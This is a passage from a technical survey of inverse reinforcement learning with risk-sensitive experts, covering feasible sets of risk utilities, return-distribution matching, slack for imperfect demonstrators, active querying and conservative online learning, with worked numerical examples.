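In a deterministic task, the policy with the largest total reward is best under any risk utility U, so demonstrations give no information about the expert's attitude to risk. If outcomes depend on chance, each choice the expert makes between gambles adds a condition that U must satisfy.

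### What one task leaves open

Lazzati and Metelli show that demonstrations in a single task can be too weak for prediction, imitation and evaluation. Their example for prediction is a two-step task, so utilities run from 0 to 2. Action A leads to a total of 0, 0.25, 0.75 or 1 with equal probability, and action B leads to 0.25 or 0.75 with equal probability. The expert takes A, which is optimal whenever U(1) is at least U(0.25) + U(0.75). Then the transition probabilities change, so that B leads to 1 with probability 0.3 and otherwise to 0. Two feasible risk utilities now disagree:

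| Risk utility | U(0.25) | U(0.75) | U(1) | Value of A after the change | Value of B after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1.99 | 0.505 | 0.597 |
| Second | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.99 | 0.748 | 0.597 |

No policy is optimal under both, so an observer who picks one of them may predict the wrong choice. The same happens in a second example, where the rewards change instead of the transition probabilities.

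However, an observer who has to act for the expert is better off than one who has to predict. Over the whole feasible set, choosing A in the new task can lose up to 0.1, and choosing B up to 0.4. The formula for two options gives A a probability of 0.8, which limits the loss to 0.08.

In the example for imitation, the expert chooses a certain 0.5 over a 9% chance of 1 and a certain 0. Under one feasible risk utility, U(0.5) is 0.1 and U(1) is about 1.11, so the 9% chance is as good as the expert's choice. Under another, U(0.5) is 1.099 and U(1) is 1.1, so the 9% chance is worse by 1. A policy that usually takes the 9% chance but sometimes takes the certain 0 can therefore fall short of the expert by any small amount ε under the first utility and by at least 1 under the second.

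An observer who picks a feasible risk utility and plans almost perfectly for it can therefore end up with a policy that does badly under the expert's own utility. But copying the expert loses nothing under either utility, because the task has not changed. The result is a reason not to commit to one utility, and Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge that an observer who only wants to imitate can learn the expert's policy directly.

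For evaluation, they use an expert who can earn a total of 0, 1 or 2 for certain and takes 2. This choice gives no information about U(1), the utility of earning 1. They give two feasible utility functions, and the policy that earns 1 is worth 0.1 under one and 1.1 under the other. Its value could be almost anything between 0 and 2, so an observer's best estimate is 1, with an error of up to 1.

### Learning the risk utility from data

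Several tasks together reveal more, as they do for reward functions. Lazzati and Metelli prove that an observer can identify the risk utility exactly after seeing all of the expert's optimal deterministic policies in every possible task of a given size, with at least three states, two actions and two steps. The proof uses tasks that offer a certain total *x* or a lottery, which pays a higher total with probability *q* and a lower one otherwise. At some *q* both options are optimal, and then

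U(x) = q × U(higher) + (1 − q) × U(lower).

For example, an expert who is indifferent between a certain 1 and a 75% chance of 2 (otherwise nothing) has U(1) = 1.5, like the cautious expert above. No real observer has unlimited tasks or an expert who reveals every tie, so this result shows only that the ambiguity can be resolved in principle.

Lazzati and Metelli also give two algorithms for limited data. The first, CATY-UL, tests whether a proposed risk utility is feasible:

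1. Use the recorded runs to estimate the distribution of the expert's total rewards, and from it the expert's value under the proposed utility.
2. Estimate the best attainable value under that utility.
3. Subtract the first value from the second, add up the differences over all the tasks, and accept the utility if the sum is within the slack.

With enough expert runs, the verdict is correct with high probability unless the sum is within ε of the slack. The number of runs needed grows as 1/ε² for a single proposed utility, and the bound for testing many utilities at once grows as 1/ε⁴.

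The second algorithm, TRACTOR-UL, looks for one utility that is nearly feasible. It starts with a guess and finds the best policy for it. It then lowers the utility of totals that this policy reaches more often than the expert does, and raises the utility of totals that the expert reaches more often. After each change, it adjusts the utility so that a larger total never has a lower utility and the utility never rises too steeply. It returns the average of its guesses.

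Neither algorithm computes a minimax-loss policy, and planning with the utility TRACTOR-UL returns means committing to that one utility. The worst-case calculation is possible in principle, because once the state includes the rounded running total, the feasible risk utilities form a polytope of reward functions and Regan and Boutilier's method of adding constraints applies. Including the running total makes the planning problem much larger.

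### Fifteen people and a money game

To see whether people behave as the model assumes, Lazzati and Metelli asked 15 members of their lab how they would play a five-step game. The game has four levels, which normally pay €0, €30, €100 and €500 per step, and the player starts on the second. At each step the player can take the normal pay, take double pay with a one-in-five chance of dropping a level, or take no pay for a one-in-three chance of climbing a level. The participants said what they would do at various levels and steps, depending on how much they had already won.

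Ten of the 15 gave answers that depended on the money already won. Someone who only wants to maximise expected winnings has no reason to do this. Lazzati and Metelli also calculated how far each participant's policy fell short of the best possible under four risk utilities:

| Risk utility | Average shortfall |
|---|---|
| Square root of winnings (cautious) | 13% |
| Participant's own, measured with separate gambles | 22% |
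| Winnings themselves (neutral) | 28% |
| Square of winnings (bold) | 45% |

The square root fitted best on average, but two participants fell short by at most 1% under all four utilities, so we can tell almost nothing from their answers about whether they are cautious or bold. For 12 of the 15 participants, the square root fitted better than their own measured utility. Lazzati and Metelli suggest that people cannot easily apply their attitude towards single gambles to a sequence of decisions, and that the square root may happen to suit this game.

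This was a very small study of the researchers' own colleagues, who answered questions instead of playing for money. The questions mentioned the amount already won, which may have prompted participants to take it into account. The study is reasonable evidence that past winnings can matter, but weak evidence for any particular risk utility. Even the square root left an average shortfall of 13%, so an observer who assumed these people were exactly optimal would probably exclude that utility.

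People may also have options that the observer doesn't know about. Someone with a standing job offer can gamble on a new business and take the job if it fails. *Outside options and risk attitude* (2025) shows that such a person appears less averse to risk than they are.

In the worked example, the observed risk aversion is only a lower bound on the true level, and the outside options can't be inferred from the expert's choices. If the target task has no such options, the expert's real utility may be missing from the feasible set, and the guarantee on the loss no longer holds.

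Random mistakes are less of an obstacle, at least in simulations. In *A Noise-Robust Elicit-to-Optimize Framework for Distortion Riskmetrics via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an algorithm roughly identified a simulated agent's attitude to risk after about 100 choices, even though the agent made the best choice only 60% of the time. (The paper uses a different family of risk measures, which reweight probabilities instead of totals.) But in one test where the true attitude was not among the candidates, the probability of a similar candidate rose to 1, so an observer can become certain of an answer that is only approximately right.

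### Matching the whole distribution of returns

An observer can avoid learning the risk utility by copying the distribution of the expert's total rewards. The value of a policy under any risk utility depends only on this distribution, so a policy that matches it exactly has an imitation gap of zero under every risk utility. *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) develops this approach for approximate matches.

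Let Fₑ(x) be the probability that the expert's total is at most *x*, and F(x) the same probability for the learner. Integration by parts gives

imitation gap = ∫ U′(x) × [F(x) − Fₑ(x)] dx,

where U′ is the slope of U. If the slope can be anything from −1 to 1, an adversary makes the gap largest by choosing 1 wherever F is above Fₑ and −1 wherever it is below. The worst gap is then the area between the two curves, which is the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions.

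Suppose the expert earns 1 for certain and the learner earns 0 or 2 on a coin toss:

| Range of totals | F | Fₑ | Area between the curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 to 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The Wasserstein distance is 1. The utility that produces a gap of this size rises until the total reaches 1 and then falls, so the expert would prefer a total of 1 to a total of 2. The feasible set excludes this utility because it contains only increasing risk utilities, whose slopes are never negative. With slopes between 0 and 1, the worst gap is 0.5, which occurs when the expert gains nothing from a total above 1. For increasing utilities, the Wasserstein distance is therefore an upper bound that can be twice the true worst gap or more.

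If the slope can be as large as L, the bound is L times the distance. Since U(0) = 0 and U(H) = H, L has to be above 1, because otherwise U can only be a straight line. The commuter who counts every minute beyond 35 tenfold has a slope of 10 there, so small differences in late arrivals can matter a lot. If the expert is optimal and the task is unchanged, the learner's worst-case suboptimality over all feasible risk utilities with slopes up to L is also at most L times the distance. The observer can use this bound without computing the feasible set.

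If the distance is ε, the learner's expected total is also within ε of the expert's, and its average over the worst 5% of runs is within 20ε of the expert's.

### Why the learner must track its total

Matching the expert's occupancy measure is not enough here. In a three-step task from Lazzati and Metelli, the expert first receives a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability, then chooses whether to take an extra 1. The expert takes it only after receiving 0, so the total is always 1. A learner who ignores the past and takes the extra 1 half the time has the same occupancy measure, but their total is 0 in a quarter of runs and 2 in another quarter. The distance between their distribution of totals and the expert's is 0.5, and no learner who ignores the past can get closer.

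Lazzati and Metelli prove that a learner can match the expert's distribution exactly by looking at the current state, the step and the total so far. Rounding rewards to multiples of θ keeps the number of totals manageable and adds an error of at most Hθ. They use policies of this kind in two algorithms:

- **RS-BC** needs no model of the environment. It counts how often the expert took each action in each combination of state, step and rounded total, and copies those frequencies.
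- **RS-KT** needs the transition probabilities. It estimates the distribution of the expert's totals, then uses a linear program to find the policy whose distribution is closest.

The bound on the number of runs that RS-BC needs grows as 1/ε³ and increases with the number of states and actions. The bound for RS-KT is a constant times H² × ln(1/δ)/ε², where δ is the allowed probability of failure, and does not depend on the number of states or actions.

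The researchers compared both algorithms with ordinary cloning and with MIMIC-MD, an earlier imitation method that is also given the transition probabilities. They generated 50 small random tasks with five steps and simulated experts whose actions depended on their history. The table gives the average distance from the expert's distribution.

| Method | 20 runs | 300 runs | 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
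| RS-BC | 0.081 | 0.022 | 0.005 |
| RS-KT | 0.095 | 0.030 | 0.011 |
| Ordinary cloning | 0.099 | 0.072 | 0.068 |
| MIMIC-MD | 0.127 | 0.074 | 0.068 |

Cloning and MIMIC-MD stopped improving because their policies ignore the past. When the simulated expert ignored the past too, cloning did slightly better than RS-BC, since it had fewer frequencies to estimate. Coarse rounding hurt RS-KT most. With θ at 0.5 instead of 0.05, its distance after 10,000 runs was 0.106, compared with 0.022 for RS-BC.

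In tasks with 300 states, RS-BC barely improved, from 0.169 with 20 runs to 0.166 with 10,000. The researchers ran only the first step of RS-KT on these tasks because the linear program was too slow. That step estimated the expert's distribution to within 0.043 from 300 runs, and they calculate that the finished policy's error would be at most twice that.

All these experts were simulated, and both new algorithms were given the reward function, which cloning does not need. If the reward function is also unknown, the learner has to match the expert's distribution under every possible reward function. Lazzati and Metelli prove that, when the transition probabilities are known, the number of demonstrations needed grows only polynomially with the size of the task. Their proof assumes that the learner can solve a difficult optimisation problem, for which they have no practical algorithm.

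## Imperfect experts and the value of further evidence

A bound on worst-case suboptimality holds only if the expert's real utility is in the feasible set. When the expert makes mistakes, whether the set contains that utility depends largely on the slack.

### Too little slack and too much

In the two-route example, the expert's route falls 20 short of the best route under u₂, so a slack of 25 keeps u₂ in the set. With a slack of 15, only u₁ would remain. The observer would then always take the expert's route and calculate a worst-case loss of zero, even though every trip would lose 20 if u₂ were the expert's real utility.

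A generous slack avoids this error but weakens the guarantee. In the drinks example, suppose the tea hasn't run out, so the observer can serve any of the three drinks.

| Slack | What the observer serves | Guaranteed loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Tea | 0 |
| 0.1 | Tea | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | Tea | 0.3 |
| 0.75 | Tea with probability 0.4, the others 0.3 each | 0.6 |
| 1 | Each drink with probability 1/3 | 0.67 |

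With a slack of 1, seeing the expert's choice does not help the observer. The effect of slack also depends on the target task. If the tea has run out, for example, the guaranteed loss is 0.5 at every level of slack.

The slack can be too small even when the feasible set has many members. If the expert took tea by mistake and prefers coffee by 0.3, an observer who allows no slack still finds many utilities that fit the choice. That observer would serve tea and lose 0.3, despite a supposed guarantee of losing nothing.

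### When the model of the expert is wrong

An observer can model how the expert makes mistakes instead of allowing slack, but the model may be wrong too. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) worked out exactly how far behaviour can depart from an assumed model before the error in the inferred reward exceeds a given threshold. They covered the standard models, including an optimal expert and one who chooses better actions more often, and concluded that a very mild departure can lead to very large errors.

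For example, suppose the commuter misses the motorway turning one morning in a hundred and takes the high street instead. An observer who assumes exact optimality must conclude that the two routes are equally good. An observer who assumes a noisy expert with β = 1 infers that the motorway is worth 4.6 more. If the commuter missed the turning one morning in a thousand, the same observer would infer a difference of 6.9. A change in behaviour of less than one percentage point therefore raises the inferred difference by half.

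A slack condition is less fragile. If the expert's occupancies change slightly, the expert's value under any bounded reward changes only slightly, so a little more slack readmits the reward functions that the change excluded. However, the observer learns less from a slack condition than from a correct model of the noise.

According to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, researchers have tried to make the models more realistic by adding detail by hand or by learning from data how people behave. The observer can also be wrong about which options the expert had. If the coffee machine was broken when the expert took tea, the choice gives no information about coffee.

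### Learning from several imperfect demonstrators

Kim and colleagues use slack to learn from several demonstrators, none of whom has to be optimal. They assign each demonstrator a slack and keep the reward functions under which every demonstrator falls short of optimal by no more than their slack.

A new demonstrator will certainly shrink the set if they visit combinations of state and action that earlier demonstrators didn't, and if their slack is small enough. Suppose earlier demonstrators visited 50 combinations, and the new one spends 20% of the time on others. A reward function that gives 1/50 to each of the 50 combinations and nothing to the rest is consistent with the earlier evidence, because every earlier demonstrator earns the maximum under it. The new demonstrator falls short of that maximum by 0.2/50 = 0.004, so any slack below 0.004 rules the function out. The threshold is this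 low because the rewards sum to one, which makes most of them tiny.

Kim and colleagues then prove two limits on the optimal policy's largest loss over the rewards that remain.

A mixture of demonstrators that behaves almost optimally limits how much the optimal policy can lose. For example, if the mixture's occupancy measure differs from the optimal one by 0.05 in total and its average slack is 0.02, the optimal policy loses at most 0.07 under any remaining reward.

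The other limit needs no demonstrator who is close to optimal, but it needs enough variety among them. Take a wrong reward function, under which the optimal policy would lose more than δ. To rule it out, there must be a demonstrator with two properties:

- Under some reward that does make the optimal policy best, this demonstrator's shortfall is within δ of the declared slack.
- Under the wrong reward, the optimal policy leads this demonstrator by even more.

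Under the wrong reward, the demonstrator's shortfall is the optimal policy's loss plus that policy's lead over the demonstrator. The loss is more than δ and the lead is more than the slack minus δ, so the total exceeds the slack, which rules out the wrong reward. If there is such a demonstrator for every wrong reward, the optimal policy's largest loss is at most δ. This argument only works if the slacks are nearly exact, which is hard to ensure when nobody knows how good the demonstrators are.

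Kim and colleagues tested the method on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals. Each demonstrator knew the right action at some of the portals and ignored the others. The learner saw 100 runs from each demonstrator and used a slack of 0.1 for all of them. The table gives the optimal policy's loss under the learned reward, averaged over 20 random maps.

| What the demonstrators knew | Method | 1 demonstrator | 20 demonstrators |
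|---|---|---|---|
| Each knew one more portal than the last | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Each knew one more portal than the last | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knew a single, different portal | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Each knew a single, different portal | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The maximum-entropy method tends to assign high rewards to whatever the demonstrators do often, including their shared mistakes. The feasible-set method recovered nearly the whole solution from demonstrators who each knew a twentieth of it.

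However, a low figure in this table doesn't prove that the learned reward is useful, because a reward that is the same everywhere would score zero. A slack of 0.1 doesn't exclude such rewards either. When rewards sum to one, any reward function with no entry above 0.1 puts every policy within 0.1 of the best. Kim and colleagues avoid uninformative rewards by choosing the reward in the set that puts the demonstrators furthest ahead of a poor baseline policy. Some of the method's success therefore comes from knowing a policy that is clearly worse.

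The second experiment doesn't have this weakness. Kim and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to judge answers to arithmetic problems that required up to five calls to tools such as addition and division. Each of five demonstrators could use only one tool and made dummy calls to the others. The trained model preferred the optimal answer to a nearly optimal one 63.7% of the time with one demonstrator and 75.2% of the time with all five. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32.3%, worse than the 50% that a constant reward would achieve.

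When the slacks are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous values and lowering them while checking performance on validation data. They leave a more principled method to future work. Good validation results can't confirm that the real reward is still in the set, so slacks chosen this way don't support a worst-case guarantee.

### Questions that lower the guaranteed loss

An observer who can question the expert can reduce the guaranteed loss without making a stronger assumption about past behaviour. Regan and Boutilier did this with yes-or-no questions about whether the reward for a given state and action is at least some number. To decide which reward to ask about, they calculate a priority for each one:

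priority = width of the reward's range × the larger of its visits under the minimax-loss policy and its visits under the adversary's policy.

They ask whether the reward with the highest priority is above the middle of its range, so either answer halves the range. A reward that neither policy ever collects has no priority, however uncertain it is.

When the tea has run out, it has a priority of zero because nobody can serve it. If the observer asks whether coffee is worth at least 0.5, either answer lowers the guaranteed loss from 0.5 to 0.33. Suppose the answer is yes and the observer then asks the same about juice. A second yes lowers the guaranteed loss to 0.25, and a no lowers it to zero, because coffee is then at least as good as juice. At that point each drink's value is still uncertain by 0.5.

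The same thing happened on a larger scale in Regan and Boutilier's random problems, where about two thirds of the uncertainty about the 50 rewards remained when the guaranteed loss reached zero. The program never asked about most of the rewards but asked up to eight questions about a few important ones. Its policy was already close to optimal after fewer than 50 questions, and the remaining questions served mainly to prove it. A simpler rule, which always asked about the reward with the widest range, left only 15.6% of the uncertainty but lowered the loss more slowly.

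Regan and Boutilier also tried choosing both the policy and the questions by maximin. The resulting policies had much larger losses under the true rewards. Because the questions were less informative, after the first few the policies even had lower worst-case returns, which maximin is meant to maximise.

Regan and Boutilier's more realistic test involved sharing computing resources between two servers, with 900 combinations of state and action. To answer each question, a server has to run a heavy optimisation and simulation. The worst-case loss fell almost to zero after 200 questions, which covered about 12% of the combinations, compared with 68% for questions chosen by maximin. They used their faster approximation in this test, so the worst-case figures may be slightly too low. In all the tests, simulated users answered every question correctly, and Regan and Boutilier leave noisy answers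 to later work.

Evidence collected this way is specific to the task. In the drinks example, suppose we add a new drink worth exactly 0.7 to the expert. Coffee could be up to 0.2 worse than the new drink or up to 0.3 better, so the guaranteed loss rises from zero to 0.12. An observer who expects the task to change therefore has a reason to keep asking after the loss reaches zero.

### Demonstrations in several environments

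A new demonstration in the right environment can also show the observer an optimal action. If an exactly optimal commuter takes the river road one morning when the motorway is closed, the observer can do the same during later closures, and the guaranteed loss falls from 1.9 to zero.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (published in November 2026) studies how to choose environments when demonstrations are expensive. A robotics laboratory, for instance, can cheaply change the weight of an object but needs a skilled operator for every demonstration. The method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the expert is noisy to a known degree. It works as follows:

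1. Collect demonstrations in each available environment in turn, until the estimate of the weights is reliable.
2. For each environment, calculate how strongly the expert's behaviour there would respond to changes in the weights.
3. Choose the environment that would reveal most about the combinations of weights that earlier demonstrations left uncertain.
4. Update the estimate and return to step 2.

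Here the worst case is over environments instead of utilities. The learner plans for a single estimated reward, and the measure is its largest loss under the expert's real reward in any available environment. After the first step, this loss shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the number of demonstrations, at a rate that doesn't depend on the number of available environments. In an environment outside the available set, some error can remain permanently if the best policy depends on weights that no demonstration could reveal. If the expert doesn't fit the assumed model, this adds a further error proportional to the expert's suboptimality.

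In one experiment, the learner could choose among 100 random mazes. A version that skipped the first step needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as taking the mazes in turn did with 100. It often chose mazes with no solution. When walls blocked every goal but left the rest of the maze open, the expert wandered at random, which showed that all the cells it could reach were equally good.

In another experiment, the researchers learned rewards from 100 demonstrations in a varied set of ten environments, then tested them in 1,000 new ones. The largest loss averaged 0.13 when the demonstration environments were chosen actively, 0.20 when they were used in turn and 0.24 when only one was used. When all ten environments revealed the same information, choosing between them brought no benefit. The problems were small, and the simulated experts fitted the assumed model exactly. The version without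 the first step usually did best, but the theory doesn't cover it.

### Learning from one task after another

Besbes and colleagues consider a series of T tasks. In each one, the observer must act before learning what the expert would have done. An adversary picks the expert's utility and all the tasks.

An observer who always follows the circumcentre policy can lose a substantial amount in every task and learn almost nothing, so the total loss grows in proportion to T.

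The problem arises when the circumcentre lies on a flat side of the feasible set. The adversary offers two options that are almost equal under the circumcentre. The observer takes the slightly better one, but the expert clearly prefers the other. This correction excludes only the utilities that favour the observer's choice, which form a thin slice along the flat side. The circumcentre therefore hardly moves, and the adversary can do the same again.

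Besbes and colleagues solve this by enclosing the feasible set in a cone with an elliptical cross-section and following the cone's axis, which is always well inside the cone. A mistake then cuts the cone through its middle, and the observer fits a smaller cone around what remains, so the adversary can no longer cause a large loss without revealing information.

However, repeated cuts can make the cone long and thin, which would allow large losses again. The observer therefore ignores a correction if the loss in that task was certain to be at most d/T, where *d* is the number of weights in the utility. These small losses add up to at most *d*, and the number of larger mistakes grows only with the logarithm of T.

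The total loss is at most a constant times d² ln(T tan α) if the initial uncertainty angle α is below 90° and not tiny. For any starting point, it is at most a constant times d⁴ ln T. Earlier methods had bounds proportional to √T. Going from a thousand tasks to a million doubles ln T but multiplies √T by about 32. The new methods also did better than two earlier ones in simulations of shoppers choosing products on a budget.

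These results require the expert's corrections to be exactly optimal, since one wrong correction could cut the real utility out of the cone. *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (2025) removes this requirement. For a utility with *n* weights, it bounds the observer's total regret by a constant times

n ln T + √(Δ n ln T),

where Δ is the total amount by which the expert's own choices fall short. The method runs a standard learning algorithm at several speeds in parallel and adapts to the expert's mistakes, so the observer never has to declare a slack. The paper also proves that no method can avoid a regret proportional to *n* in the worst case.

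### The price of caution while learning

An observer who learns while acting may have to try options that turn out badly. Two papers from 2026 calculate how much the observer loses by avoiding such risks, one when the user's preferences are unknown and the other when a machine's behaviour is unknown.

*Conservative Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2026) considers a system that shows a user two items at a time and observes which one the user prefers. The preferences are uncertain, but in each round the system has a trusted baseline item and knows how good it is. An item's score is its probability of beating the best item available. After every round, the total score of the better item from each pair so far must be at least 1 − α times the baseline's total, where α is a small number such as 0.05.

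The system shows the most informative pair of promising items whenever it is confident of meeting this condition. Otherwise it shows the baseline next to another informative item. Showing the baseline next to itself would be just as safe, but the user's choice would be random and provide no information.

Deb and colleagues prove that caution adds only a fixed amount to the bound on total regret, however long the system runs. Halving α, which makes the condition stricter, roughly quadruples that amount.

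In simulations with 10,000 rounds and an α of 0.05, a learner without the condition fell to 84% of the baseline's total score and stayed below the required 95% for about the first 100 rounds. The cautious learner never fell below 99%, but its regret was 1.39 times that of the learner without the condition. Always choosing the baseline led to 3.5 times the cautious learner's regret. With a more general class of utilities and a stricter condition, the cautious learner's regret was 2.69 times that of the learner without the condition. Deb and colleagues tuned their algorithms beyond what the theory covers, so the safety in these simulations is an experimental result. The condition also protects only the better item in each pair, and the other can be poor.

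Caution can reduce performance far more when the uncertainty is about how a system responds to actions. Saligrama (2026), in *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?*, assumes the reward is known and compares a controller that must be safe under every plausible model of the system with one given the correct model.

The main example is a machine that may be healthy or worn. A command of strength *u* earns a reward of *u*. In a worn machine, the command also uses up θu² of a limited safety margin *m*, where θ measures the wear, while a healthy machine loses none. After each command, a sensor gives a reading with mean θu if the machine is worn and zero if it is healthy, plus noise of standard deviation σ.

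Until the controller is almost sure that the machine is healthy, the sum of the squares of its commands is at most m/θ. The information in the readings depends on the same sum, so it cannot exceed θm/(2σ²), however long the controller waits. But the evidence needed to rule out wear grows with the number of rounds, because Saligrama requires the probability of an accident to shrink as the run gets longer.

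For example, let θ be 0.1, *m* be 10 and σ be 1, with commands between 0 and 1. Over 10,000 rounds, a controller informed that the machine is healthy earns 10,000, while one that always allows for wear earns at most 1,000. If the allowed accident probability is one in 100 million, Saligrama's bound implies that when the machine is healthy, every safe controller earns on average at least 2,700 less than the informed one. This shortfall grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

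A controller does much better when it can repeat a test that is both safe and informative. In Saligrama's braking example, braking as hard as possible is such a test, and the total regret grows only as √(T log T). Deb and colleagues' system can similarly keep learning from comparisons with the baseline without using up a safety margin.
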